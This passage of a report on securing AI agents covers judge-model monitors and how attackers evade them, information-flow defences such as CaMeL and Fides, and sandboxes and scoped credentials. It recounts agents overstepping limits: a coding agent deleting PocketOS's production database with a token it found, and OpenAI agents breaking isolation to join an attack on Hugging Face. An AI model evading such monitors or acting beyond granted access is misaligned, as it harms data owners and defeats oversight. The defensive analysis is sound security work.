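The biggest weakness of these results is that Ge assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the judge and doesn't revise an attack after it fails. In an additional test with 30 calls designed to evade a judge, interception fell to 50% for GPT-4o-mini and 63% for Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. The judges did worst on calls that falsely claimed authority, stopping only 30% to 50% of them. Thirty calls are too few to establish a reliable rate, but the drop is large enough that nobody should expect 93% interception against a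 determined attacker.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

More than half of Ge's test calls were malicious, whereas most calls in an organisation are presumably legitimate. This changes what a stop means. The share of stops that are correct is

PPV = (IR × π) / (IR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

where IR is the interception rate, FPR is the false alarm rate and π is the share of calls that are harmful. PPV stands for positive predictive value.

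Suppose an organisation's agents make 10,000 calls and 1% of them are harmful. Based on its Chinese figures, GPT-4o-mini as the judge would stop 93 of the 100 harmful calls and 3.2% of the 9,900 legitimate ones, or about 317, so only 22.7% of its stops would be correct. Ge at one point attributes the 22.7% to the best local judge (one that an organisation can run on its own hardware), but GPT-4o-mini is a cloud model. The best local judge, Qwen2.5-14B, would stop 98 harmful calls and about 960 legitimate ones, so only 9.3% of its stops would be correct.

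The cascade with GPT-4o-mini raises the share of stops that are correct to 32.8%, or about two false alarms for every correct stop. In English, the share for GPT-4o-mini alone is 7.3%. The 1% attack rate is Ge's assumption, and these shares fall if attacks are rarer.

Whether these false alarms matter depends on what happens after the judge stops a call. If the agent can find another way to finish the job, a false alarm may delay it by only a few seconds. If each stop goes to a person, 317 needless interruptions will probably lead that person to approve calls without reading them. Jing and colleagues warn that frustrated users may disable the guardrail or grant broader permissions. An organisation choosing a judge should therefore care at least as much about its false alarm rate as about its interception rate, which is usually the headline figure.

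### Sending only risky calls to the judge

An organisation can use the judge only for calls where a mistake would do serious harm. Ge suggests having a language model check deletions, transactions and calls to outside networks, while a faster filter checks read-only and sandboxed calls.

Sending only the higher-risk calls to the judge can greatly reduce false alarms and delay. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 calls are low-risk and all 100 harmful calls are among the other 2,000. Then 5% of the calls the judge checks are harmful. GPT-4o-mini still stops 93 of the harmful calls, but its false alarms fall from 317 to about 61, and 60.5% of its stops are correct. The 8,000 low-risk calls also avoid most of the delay.

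The calculation assumes that the router sorts every harmful call correctly. Ge's proposed fast filter is one of the older classifiers, which stopped only 8% to 10% of injected and poisoned calls in the tests. If the router labelled 20 of the 100 harmful calls low-risk and sent them to that filter, it would catch about two of them, and the whole system would catch about 76 instead of 93.

Such mistakes are easy to make because risk often doesn't depend on the type of tool. Uploading code may be routine if the repository is private but a leak if it is public. The router is itself a rule gate, so somebody has to anticipate these cases.

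### Google's semantic governance policies

Google offers a judge model as a managed service, in which administrators write rules in plain English and a language model applies them to each proposed call. The service was still in preview in November 2026, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes the process:

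1. The agent's model returns a response that contains a proposed tool call.
2. Agent Gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its model, intercepts the response and retrieves the rules for that agent.
3. The gateway sends the call, the rules and the conversation history to a policy engine.
4. The engine tests whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the organisation's rules. The call has to pass both tests.
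5. If it fails either one, the engine replaces it with a denial message, so the agent never receives a call to carry out.

The user-intent test is on by default and works without written rules. In Google Cloud's example, which is close to this report's running example, the engine rejects an email that the agent tries to send while summarising a calendar.

Pogorelec recounts a fuller example from Google, about a finance team's agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. Under its one policy, unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses. An email to the company's controller passes the policy test, but an email to an outside investor fails. Later, the agent reads a document containing a hidden instruction to delete a folder of drafts. The intent test stops the deletion because the user didn't ask for it and no policy allows it.

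A rule gate could check the investor's address with more certainty than the judge, but the judge is useful because a rule gate couldn't easily recognise unreleased results in the text of an email. Whoever writes a plain-language rule has to anticipate arguments that might persuade the judge. Google's policy, for example, applies "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". Some of Google Cloud's other examples, such as refusing automated refunds above $75, are simple comparisons of numbers and would be better as code.

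The judge also depends on the facts in its input. Google advises customers to put any fact that a policy needs, such as the earnings date, into the agent's instructions. Google's judge reads the conversation history too. If that history contains tool results, as an agent's requests to its model usually do, text planted in them can reach the judge, which Anthropic's design tries to prevent.

Google warns that verdicts may vary and recommends a dry run, in which the engine records its verdicts without enforcing them. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* describes a similar step for access controls, with a report of everything the controls would have blocked. A dry run is good for finding false alarms, because staff can review the calls that would have been blocked and recognise legitimate work. It is much less useful for finding missed attacks, because ordinary traffic contains few attacks and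 the log doesn't mark the ones that the judge allowed. The overview gives no error rates, so a cautious customer would have to plant test attacks.

Google's engine also has a serious gap in coverage because it doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which applications deliver in pieces as the model generates them. Many applications stream responses, and the engine doesn't check the tool calls in them. Organisations should check whether their applications use streaming before they spend time on the wording of policies.

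### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran commands or changed files, and users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic built auto mode to replace most of these prompts with a classifier. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

Auto mode routes calls by risk. File reads and searches skip the classifier. Edits inside the user's project also skip it, because the user can review them in the version history. Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and the creation of sub-agents go to the classifier, unless one of the user's narrow permission rules allows them. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python script, because they would let the agent bypass the classifier.

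The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without written reasoning, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it flags the call, the second stage examines the same input again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic published these error rates for a version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 real actions beyond the user's request | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
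|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

As in Ge's cascade, the second stage can only overturn blocks, so it removes false alarms but misses more harmful calls. The low false alarm rate matters a lot when attacks are rare. If 1% of 10,000 calls were harmful and these rates applied, auto mode would stop 83 harmful calls and about 40 legitimate ones, so roughly two-thirds of its stops would be correct. If only 0.1% were harmful, about 17% of its stops would be correct. The miss rate of 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

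In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history. This complicates the case for judge models, since interpreting meaning is the reason to use one. Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

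When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. This keeps the disruption from false alarms fairly small. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user, or ends the process if no user is available.

Sub-agents need an extra check because the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, which can make a task the user never requested look fully authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the orchestrator assigns it. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results go back to the orchestrator, but by then it can only attach a warning.

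Later tests that Anthropic ran or paid for are more favourable. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one approval prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Apollo had shared some of the attacks with Anthropic, but the strengthened classifier also caught about half of those it had previously missed in a set that Anthropic had never received.

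Another result is weak evidence for the classifier, because almost none of the attacks would have succeeded without it. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the evaluator had optimised the attacks against an older model, and they succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode.

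Auto mode did much worse in a test that used ambiguous requests. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 253 actions, in which auto mode let through 81% of those that exceeded the user's authorisation and stopped 19.8% of the legitimate ones. The experiment appears to be AmPermBench, whose prompts *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes as deliberately ambiguous. Only 160 of the actions reached the classifier. The published figures imply that, of the 115 unauthorised actions let through, 51 skipped the classifier because of risk routing and the classifier approved the other 64. The summary is second-hand and the experiment used an early version of auto mode, so the exact rates may not hold today, but the result is worrying because ambiguous requests are common at work.

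Companies that use auto mode often add firmer limits around it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, ban the most dangerous commands outright. At Gusto, a business software company, one engineer checks each call by hand when he works on production systems. Gusto also found that the classifier denied at least one call in roughly 10% of sessions, and took this as evidence that the classifier was useful. The figure doesn't separate correct denials from false alarms, so it can't establish that.

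## The case for keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A rule gate and a judge model both act after the agent has proposed a call, and by then planted text may already have led it to propose a bad one. Some researchers would rather build the system so that text from outside can't determine which calls the agent makes.

The best argument for keeping untrusted text away from decisions is that attackers can keep rewording an invitation with planted text until it gets past an agent's defences. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study whose attacks beat one combination of trained defences every time and 12 other defences about as easily. If planted text cannot influence which tool the agent chooses, rewording it does not help the attacker.

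### Labels for trust and secrecy

Most of these designs use information-flow control, which Dorothy Denning formalised in 1976. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts it with ordinary access control, which only allows or forbids an agent's use of a tool. In information-flow control, software tracks data by labelling each piece, working out new labels when data mix, and checking the labels before a tool runs.

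Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label, which is a simple provenance label, records whether data are trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label lists the people who may read them. When software derives z from x and y, z gets the join of their labels:

ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers listed in both labels. Suppose the employee and an outsider may read the outsider's invitation, while the employee and the personnel department may read the employee's salary record. Text that draws on both is untrusted, and only the employee may read it.

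Two rules then cover most tool calls:

- Trusted action: a call with real consequences may run only if the decision to make it came from trusted data.
- Permitted flow: a call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

If the assistant reads the invitation and then proposes to email the salary to an outside address, the call breaks both rules, whether or not the gate recognises the planted sentence as an attack.

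A language model mixes everything it reads, and software can't reliably trace which part of the context produced which words. The safe assumption is therefore that the model's output is no more trustworthy than its least trusted input. Under this assumption, once an ordinary agent has read one invitation from outside the organisation, all its later decisions count as untrusted.

### CaMeL step by step

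CaMeL, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem by using two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to summarise the week's meetings and email the summary to her manager.

1. A privileged model receives her request and nothing from outside. It writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

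```
meetings = read_calendar("this week")
summary  = quarantined_model("Summarise these", meetings)
send_email(to="manager@company.example", body=summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the invitations and records where each came from and who may read it.
3. The interpreter passes the invitations to a quarantined model, which can read text but can't call tools. The answer goes into the variable `summary`, and the privileged model doesn't see it.
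4. The interpreter gives the summary the combined labels of everything that went into it.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

In this case the labels permit the right action. The employee chose both the email tool and the recipient, so the policy allows the email if the manager may read all the meetings. The planted instruction to send the salary reached only a model with no tools.

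The invitation could still make the quarantined model leave a meeting out of the summary, or add a sentence asking the manager to forward a file. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final output to people, so a person may follow an instruction that the agent was unable to act on.

Separating the models isn't enough without the labels. If the program asks the quarantined model to find the organiser's address, a hostile invitation can supply a different one, and the program will send the email there even though the privileged model's plan was sensible. CaMeL's policy can refuse a recipient that came from untrusted text, but this also stops an employee from telling the organiser they are running late, unless the calendar system verifies the address. Finer labels help. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate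 a sender's address, so software could trust that field but not the rest of the message.

### When the next step depends on an email

Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible because it plans one call at a time. When a tool returns data that would lower the trust level of the agent's context, Fides hides the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it, which marks the agent's context as untrusted from then on.

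Fides can also limit how much an answer reveals. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model returns yes or no, and the planner receives only that answer. If the answer is yes, another query extracts the date and participants into a hidden variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool. Fides records the answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text while rejecting a free-form one. An attacker could still trigger a false event, but could not make the assistant send an email instead.

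Keeping untrusted text away from decisions doesn't work if the employee asks the assistant to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email. The next step could be almost anything, and the planner has to read the list to choose it. If Fides opens the email, the trusted-action rule blocks every consequential call that follows, even though the list is harmless and the employee asked for the work. CaMeL's program can contain branches and loops, but the privileged model has to write them without seeing the list. The colleague's list also gets the same label as an attacker's would, because both are untrusted text.

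Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo as depending on untrusted data in this way, including 16 in the banking and Slack settings. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and Fides blocks these tasks by design.

### Six designs and what they give up

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

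| Design | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results. | The agent can't respond to what it finds, or do anything off the menu. |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of calls before it reads outside data. | The agent can't add steps, and outside text can still change what a call contains. |
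| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | The answers carry little detail, and a hostile document can still get itself misclassified. |
| Dual LLM | A planner with tools handles outside text only by variable name, while a model without tools reads it. | The planner can't base a decision on text it can't see. |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL. | The program must anticipate every case, and outside text can still alter an email's body. |
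| Context minimisation | The system turns the user's request into a query, then removes the request before the model writes its reply. | The model loses details of the request that might have improved the reply. |

Unlike the others, context minimisation guards against the user's own prompt. For example, a car buyer who tries to talk a sales chatbot into a huge discount can influence the database search but not the quote that follows.

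An organisation can use different designs for different tasks. An invoice sorter can work with yes-or-no answers, but a research assistant probably can't. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of model can offer reliable guarantees, so their designs limit what an agent can do.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, and pairs each task with the attacker goals in the same setting. Costa and colleagues attacked the agent with planted instructions that named its tools. The table shows their results with GPT-4o, with completion rates from runs without attacks.

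| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Fides with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Full protection reduced the share of tasks completed from 84% to 50%, averaged over the four settings. Fides did better than an ordinary agent with labels added, by about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a reasoning model. Stronger models can complete some of the lost tasks because they use the variables more competently, but they can't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

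The zeros exclude three attacks against Fides with checks that AgentDojo counted as successful, but that Costa and colleagues discounted after reviewing them by hand. The attacks they discounted included calls that the policy had blocked, but also messages that the policy allows and altered text that didn't change the agent's actions. An organisation might still object to some of those messages and alterations. More importantly, Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the checks had nearly perfect labels. A company labelling its own mail and files won't have labels that accurate.

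The evidence here on CaMeL's 2025 results is second-hand. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks, and Tallam and Miller put its completion rate at 67%, though their citation for the figure leads to a different paper. The later tests in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) are more useful. Every model tested with CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks, even with policy enforcement switched off. On this benchmark, hiding outside text from the planner seems to provide most of the protection, and the policies matter for attacks that change the data in a call.

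Nikolaou and colleagues reran CaMeL on all 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 of the 48 failed tasks, the model's plan wouldn't have worked anyway. Policies stopped at least 17 others, so a better model would prevent only some of the failures.

### Counting approvals instead of lost tasks

Kolluri and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the Fides team, reply that these comparisons are unfair to labels. Many real agents ask a person for approval before every consequential call, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only when a call fails a check. They measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without any human approval. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3%, the same agent with labels finished 35.5%, and Fides finished 50.1%.

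The paper's own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It adds to Fides a planner that is given the labels and policies and must justify opening a variable before doing so. With o4-mini and approvals allowed, Prudentia completed about as many tasks as Fides (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed roughly half as many approvals.

This is a good reply for an organisation that would otherwise have staff approve every payment. It is weaker for one that would otherwise use a judge model, because systems that use one, such as Claude Code's auto mode, also remove most approvals.

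Prudentia can also handle the to-do list by asking the user to endorse the email, which relabels its text as trusted. The user then approves a ten-item list once instead of ten times. This is risky because the endorsement covers everything in the email, including any instruction the user failed to notice. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people judge such requests correctly, but Hossain and colleagues' volunteers often approved unsafe actions. An endorsement screen should at least show the full text and its source, and endorsing a named set of actions would be safer than endorsing the whole email.

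On WASP, a benchmark of browser agents on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. However, the legitimate tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to act on what an outsider had written. The result is therefore a fair test of the protection but provides little evidence of how much legitimate work the protection would prevent.

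### Labels that spread from agent to agent

Labels could be especially useful when an orchestrator writes instructions for a sub-agent. If the orchestrator has read an outside invitation, its instructions inherit the untrusted label, and the sub-agent's gate can prevent them from being treated as the user's request. This addresses the invoice case from Surapani and colleagues, in which a finance sub-agent received a payment request from an email as if it were an ordinary instruction.

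The drawback is label creep, in which restrictive labels spread until they cover most of the system. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it for several arrangements of agents. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, with some calls marked as sensitive. Any agent that received or relayed sensitive data took on the sensitive label and never lost it. The researchers then measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

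Passing messages through an orchestrator led to more labelled calls than direct links did, because the orchestrator picked up a label from one agent and passed it to the rest. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, the increase was about 5 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a hierarchy of managers and about 3 for a ring. Across the nine arrangements compared, those with more direct links had fewer labelled calls (a rank correlation of −0.96).

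Dividing the work among more agents also reduced creep, since each had its own context. But linking every agent directly to every other takes 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20, and someone has to monitor them. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents seems more practical. This reduced creep in every arrangement, though no arrangement eliminated it.

The simulation had no language model and no way to remove a label. It also counted calls made under a sensitive label whether or not a policy would block them, so its percentages don't predict how many tasks a real system would fail to complete. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and untrusted labels should spread the same way because they follow the same join rule.

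Other 2026 systems try to contain the problem:

- ELBA, the agent in *Language-Based Agent Control*, lets a sub-agent call tools until it reads untrusted data, and restricts its calls after that. CaMeL's quarantined model can't call tools at all.
- *SafeFlow* (2026) has a rule against untrusted content flowing into any component that plans, routes work or sets tool policy, and it rejects output that doesn't fit its fixed set of labels.

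Another option, described by Costa and colleagues, is to identify which messages influenced an answer and generate the answer again from those alone. The new answer can carry a less restrictive label because the model didn't see the other messages when generating it. This method requires extra model calls, and Fides doesn't include it.

### Labels lost in summaries and shared memory

Labels can also disappear while they are still needed. Suppose an agent summarises an outsider's invitation and saves the summary in a shared notes file, which another agent reads a week later. If the file can't store labels, the second agent may mistake the outsider's text for the company's own.

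Summaries aren't a problem in a fully tracked system, because Fides gives each one the join of the labels on everything the model read, whether or not it repeats the outsider's words. In the formal model behind Fides, anything a tool writes to storage also keeps its label. The guarantee therefore ends where text enters a store that the software doesn't track, and organisations should probably treat anything they read back from such a store as untrusted.

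*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) proposes looking for influence as well as copied text. Its system, NeuroTaint, tracks outside data through rewording, the decisions it affects and memory that lasts between sessions. Cai and Wen report that it detected such flows substantially better than Fides on 400 of their own scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. But NeuroTaint works offline, so it can help investigators trace the route of an attack but can't stop the tool call.

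Tracking labelled data does not catch every leak. Tallam and Miller describe a program that contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number. Each request is harmless on its own, but the site's owner can learn the number by counting them. Costa and colleagues prove that their method prevents direct flows of secret data, but it does not prevent this kind of inference. A stronger guarantee would require banning nearly every outwardly visible action after the agent had read anything private, which they reasonably consider too restrictive.

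### Harm that starts with a trusted source

CaMeL and Fides both treat the user's request as trusted. If an employee asks the assistant to send customer records to a competitor, the decision counts as trusted, so the trusted-action rule does not block it. The same is true if she unknowingly pastes an attacker's text into her request. Both systems also treat tool descriptions as trusted, which is questionable when an outside company runs the server.

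Tallam and Miller suggest screening the user's prompt for suspicious links and phrases. This may catch careless attacks, but it brings back the guesswork that labels were supposed to avoid. It would be better to label pasted text and uploaded files separately from typed text, though the user has to tell the system which is which.

Nikolaou and colleagues tackle unsafe requests with rules about the whole plan. In one of their tests, a user of a security team's agent says that a computer may be compromised, that time is short and that the agent should skip the approval and isolate the machine. A simplified version of CaMeL, which tracked only untrusted data, let the resulting plan through. CaMeLoT translated the plan into a model of every path it could take and checked it against this rule, among others:

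Always(isolate computer ⇒ approval already requested)

It rejected the plan before any tool ran. It also caught the other three unsafe plans that a model wrote from users' requests, while the simplified CaMeL caught none. Nikolaou and colleagues expected this result because they chose rules that labels can't express, and four plans are too few to estimate a miss rate. The rule also has a gap, because it requires only that the agent request approval, not that anyone grant it.

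## The case for limiting what the environment allows

Rules can have gaps, a judge model can accept weak evidence of consent, and text can lose its provenance label when it enters an untracked file. On the fourth view, the organisation should assume that all these checks have failed and that an attacker now chooses every call the agent makes. It should then work out the worst those calls could do and remove the access that makes it possible.

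This approach doesn't require anyone to predict the attack. If the calendar assistant can read only one week of one calendar and cannot send anything out, the worst it can do is give the employee a misleading summary, however persuasive the planted text is. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic takes a similar approach with its own products, favouring fixed limits on an agent's files, network and execution environment over relying solely on permission prompts or safeguards in the model.

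### Isolating files and processes

A sandbox is a restricted space in which an agent's code runs. The code can open a file or start another program only through the operating system, which can block the request. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code that uses existing security features of Linux and macOS. The agent can read and write files in its working folder but can't change files anywhere else. The limits also cover any script or program that a command starts. This is an advantage over a gate that checks only the command, because a command to run a script doesn't show what the script does.

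Suppose the employee asks an agent to free some space on her laptop, and it runs a command that would delete the whole disk. The operating system blocks every deletion outside the working folder, so she loses at most the contents of that folder, whether an attacker planted the command or the agent made a mistake.

Suppose she asks the agent to email a question about her salary to Maria in personnel, and it picks Maria in sales. The email is well formed, the agent has permission to use the email tool, and no file outside the folder changes. The sandbox lets the email through because, at the level of files and processes, it is no different from an email to the right Maria.

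Even for files, this kind of sandbox has weak points. Blocking changes outside the folder may still let the agent read files there, and some of those could contain passwords. When Claude Code tries to reach something outside the sandbox, the user is notified and can allow it. The hard limit then depends on user approval, and users approved nearly all of the older prompts.

### Limiting outgoing traffic

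A network limit controls which servers the agent's code can contact. In Claude Code's sandbox, internet traffic must go through a proxy, a program that connects only to approved servers. If a planted instruction leads the agent to upload the employee's salary to an attacker's website, the proxy blocks the connection.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, an agent could send out any secret file it can read, and without file limits, it could break out of the sandbox and regain network access.

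However, a list of approved servers doesn't control who finally receives the data. The email to the wrong Maria goes to the company's own mail server, which has to be on the list for the agent to send any email. An email to a stranger would go through the same server. The company could configure that server to refuse outside recipients, but this would block many legitimate emails and still allow the one to Maria in sales.

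### Short-lived, narrow and hidden credentials

Mailboxes, databases and payment services usually check a credential before accepting a call. The simplest kind is a static API key, which is essentially a password for software. Anyone who holds the key can use it, and the service can't distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one, as Surapani and colleagues point out.

A just-in-time credential is safer. The agent starts with a credential that proves only which software it is. When it proposes a call, a separate service checks the user, the policy and the call, and issues a token if the action is acceptable. For the calendar task, the token might allow the agent to read one calendar for five minutes. This short lifetime would prevent a thief from using the token the next day, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who controlled the agent during those five minutes.

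A credential can only be as narrow as the permissions the service supports. OAuth, a common standard for letting software act on a person's behalf, divides permission into scopes such as `email.send`, which allows an agent to send email but doesn't restrict the recipient. The scope `files.read` doesn't limit the agent to the documents the task requires or restrict how often it may read them. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can add details of a particular transaction, so a token could in principle name one recipient. This helps if the employee or a trusted directory supplies the address. If the agent supplies the wrong address, the token will permit email to the wrong person.

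The credential can also stay hidden from the model. The model proposes a call without the credential, and ordinary software adds it before the call reaches the tool. Planted text can't make the model reveal a credential that isn't in its context, but it can still lead the model to propose a call that uses the credential, which makes the agent a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

Permissions also tend to grow. An agent that starts with calendar access may later gain tools for email and payments, which expands what it can do even if nobody deploys new code. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval or new limits whenever this happens.

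### The tool's own permission check

Every route to a mailbox ends at the mail service, even when a sub-agent's code has bypassed the gate, so a permission check there is hard to evade. The service can decide based on a person's role, attributes of the request, or a relationship such as who owns the record.

The service must also be able to identify the person the agent is acting for. If the assistant logs into the personnel system with its own account, and that account can read every record, the system will return anyone's salary. If the assistant also presents trustworthy proof that it is acting for the employee, the system can refuse everything except her own record.

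The planted invitation contains a request for her own record. She is allowed to read it and to send email, so the personnel system and the mail service each receive a legitimate request. The harm comes from combining the two requests, and neither service has enough information to detect it.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. No attacker was involved. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it found a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Crane said this single call deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

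Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to call Railway's API, which lets programs control the service. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* reports that somebody had created it only to manage website domains.

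Mondaq also claims that Railway gave every token full permissions, but Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens for a single workspace or project, and says a project token can cover just one environment. He concedes that Railway didn't make the choice of tokens obvious and that the easiest path produced the broadest one. Both accounts may be partly right, because the narrower tokens, as he describes them, limit which projects a program can reach but not which operations it can perform there.

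If the token had worked only in the test environment, Railway would have refused the call to delete a production volume. But if PocketOS needed the token to manage domains in production, a token limited to production might still have allowed the deletion. A sandbox might have kept the token out of the agent's reach, but only if it stopped the agent from reading unrelated files, not just from changing them. A delay before deletion would have been the most dependable limit here, because it works even when a token grants too much access.

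Railway's dashboard already had such a delay, which gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion. The agent used the API, which had no delay. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full. The company keeps off-site backups for disasters, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

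### Making actions reversible

After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and also began delaying the deletion of backups. It also offers staged changes, which collect proposed changes and show what they would alter. A reviewer can discard individual changes, and nothing takes effect until somebody deploys them.

A draft email works in much the same way. If the assistant can write drafts but not send them, the employee has a chance to notice that one is addressed to the wrong Maria. She may still miss the mistake, just as volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study often missed unsafe actions, so a draft should show the recipient's full address and department.

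Actions stay reversible only if the agent can't take the final step. If the same token lets an agent create a change and deploy it, or delete a database and purge the backups, a hijacked agent can take both steps. Somebody also has to notice the problem in time, and 48 hours may not be enough over a long weekend.

Deletions are easier to reverse than disclosures, because a company can restore a database from a backup but can't take back a salary figure that an outsider has seen. Delays and backups therefore suit actions that destroy data, while actions that reveal data need a check before they take effect.

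### When agents share a machine, an account or a message store

Limits that work for each agent alone can fail for a group. Suppose one agent can read personnel records but has no network access, and another can send email but can't open personnel records. Neither can leak a salary by itself. But if they share a folder, the first can save the salary there and the second can email it. Each agent stays within its own limits, but together they can do what one agent with both sets of permissions could do.

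A shared machine creates the same problem if one agent can read another's files or credentials. A shared account gives every agent whatever access any of them needs, and the service can't distinguish one agent's calls from another's. Message stores are harder to identify because a notes file or a ticket queue can serve as one. An organisation should therefore set limits for the whole group of agents that can pass data to one another, including through services not intended for communication.

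Research on how such threats develop over time is scarce. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classified 116 papers by the part of the system they concern and how quickly the threat appears. Only 9 of the 144 classifications concerned slow or hidden threats in multi-agent coordination, outside suppliers or governance. One person did the classifying, so the exact count is uncertain, but the gap is large.

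In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another during a security evaluation, although the company had meant to isolate them, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

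OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a new design, which assumes that an attacker may already control any one workload, service or computer. The main changes to the environment are:

- High-risk code has to run in virtual machines, with one layer of network controls at the sandbox and an independent layer in the surrounding computer cluster.
- High-risk workloads can't reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached service that some workflows need.
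- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing shared services that could provide a way around these limits.
- Extra controls aim to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

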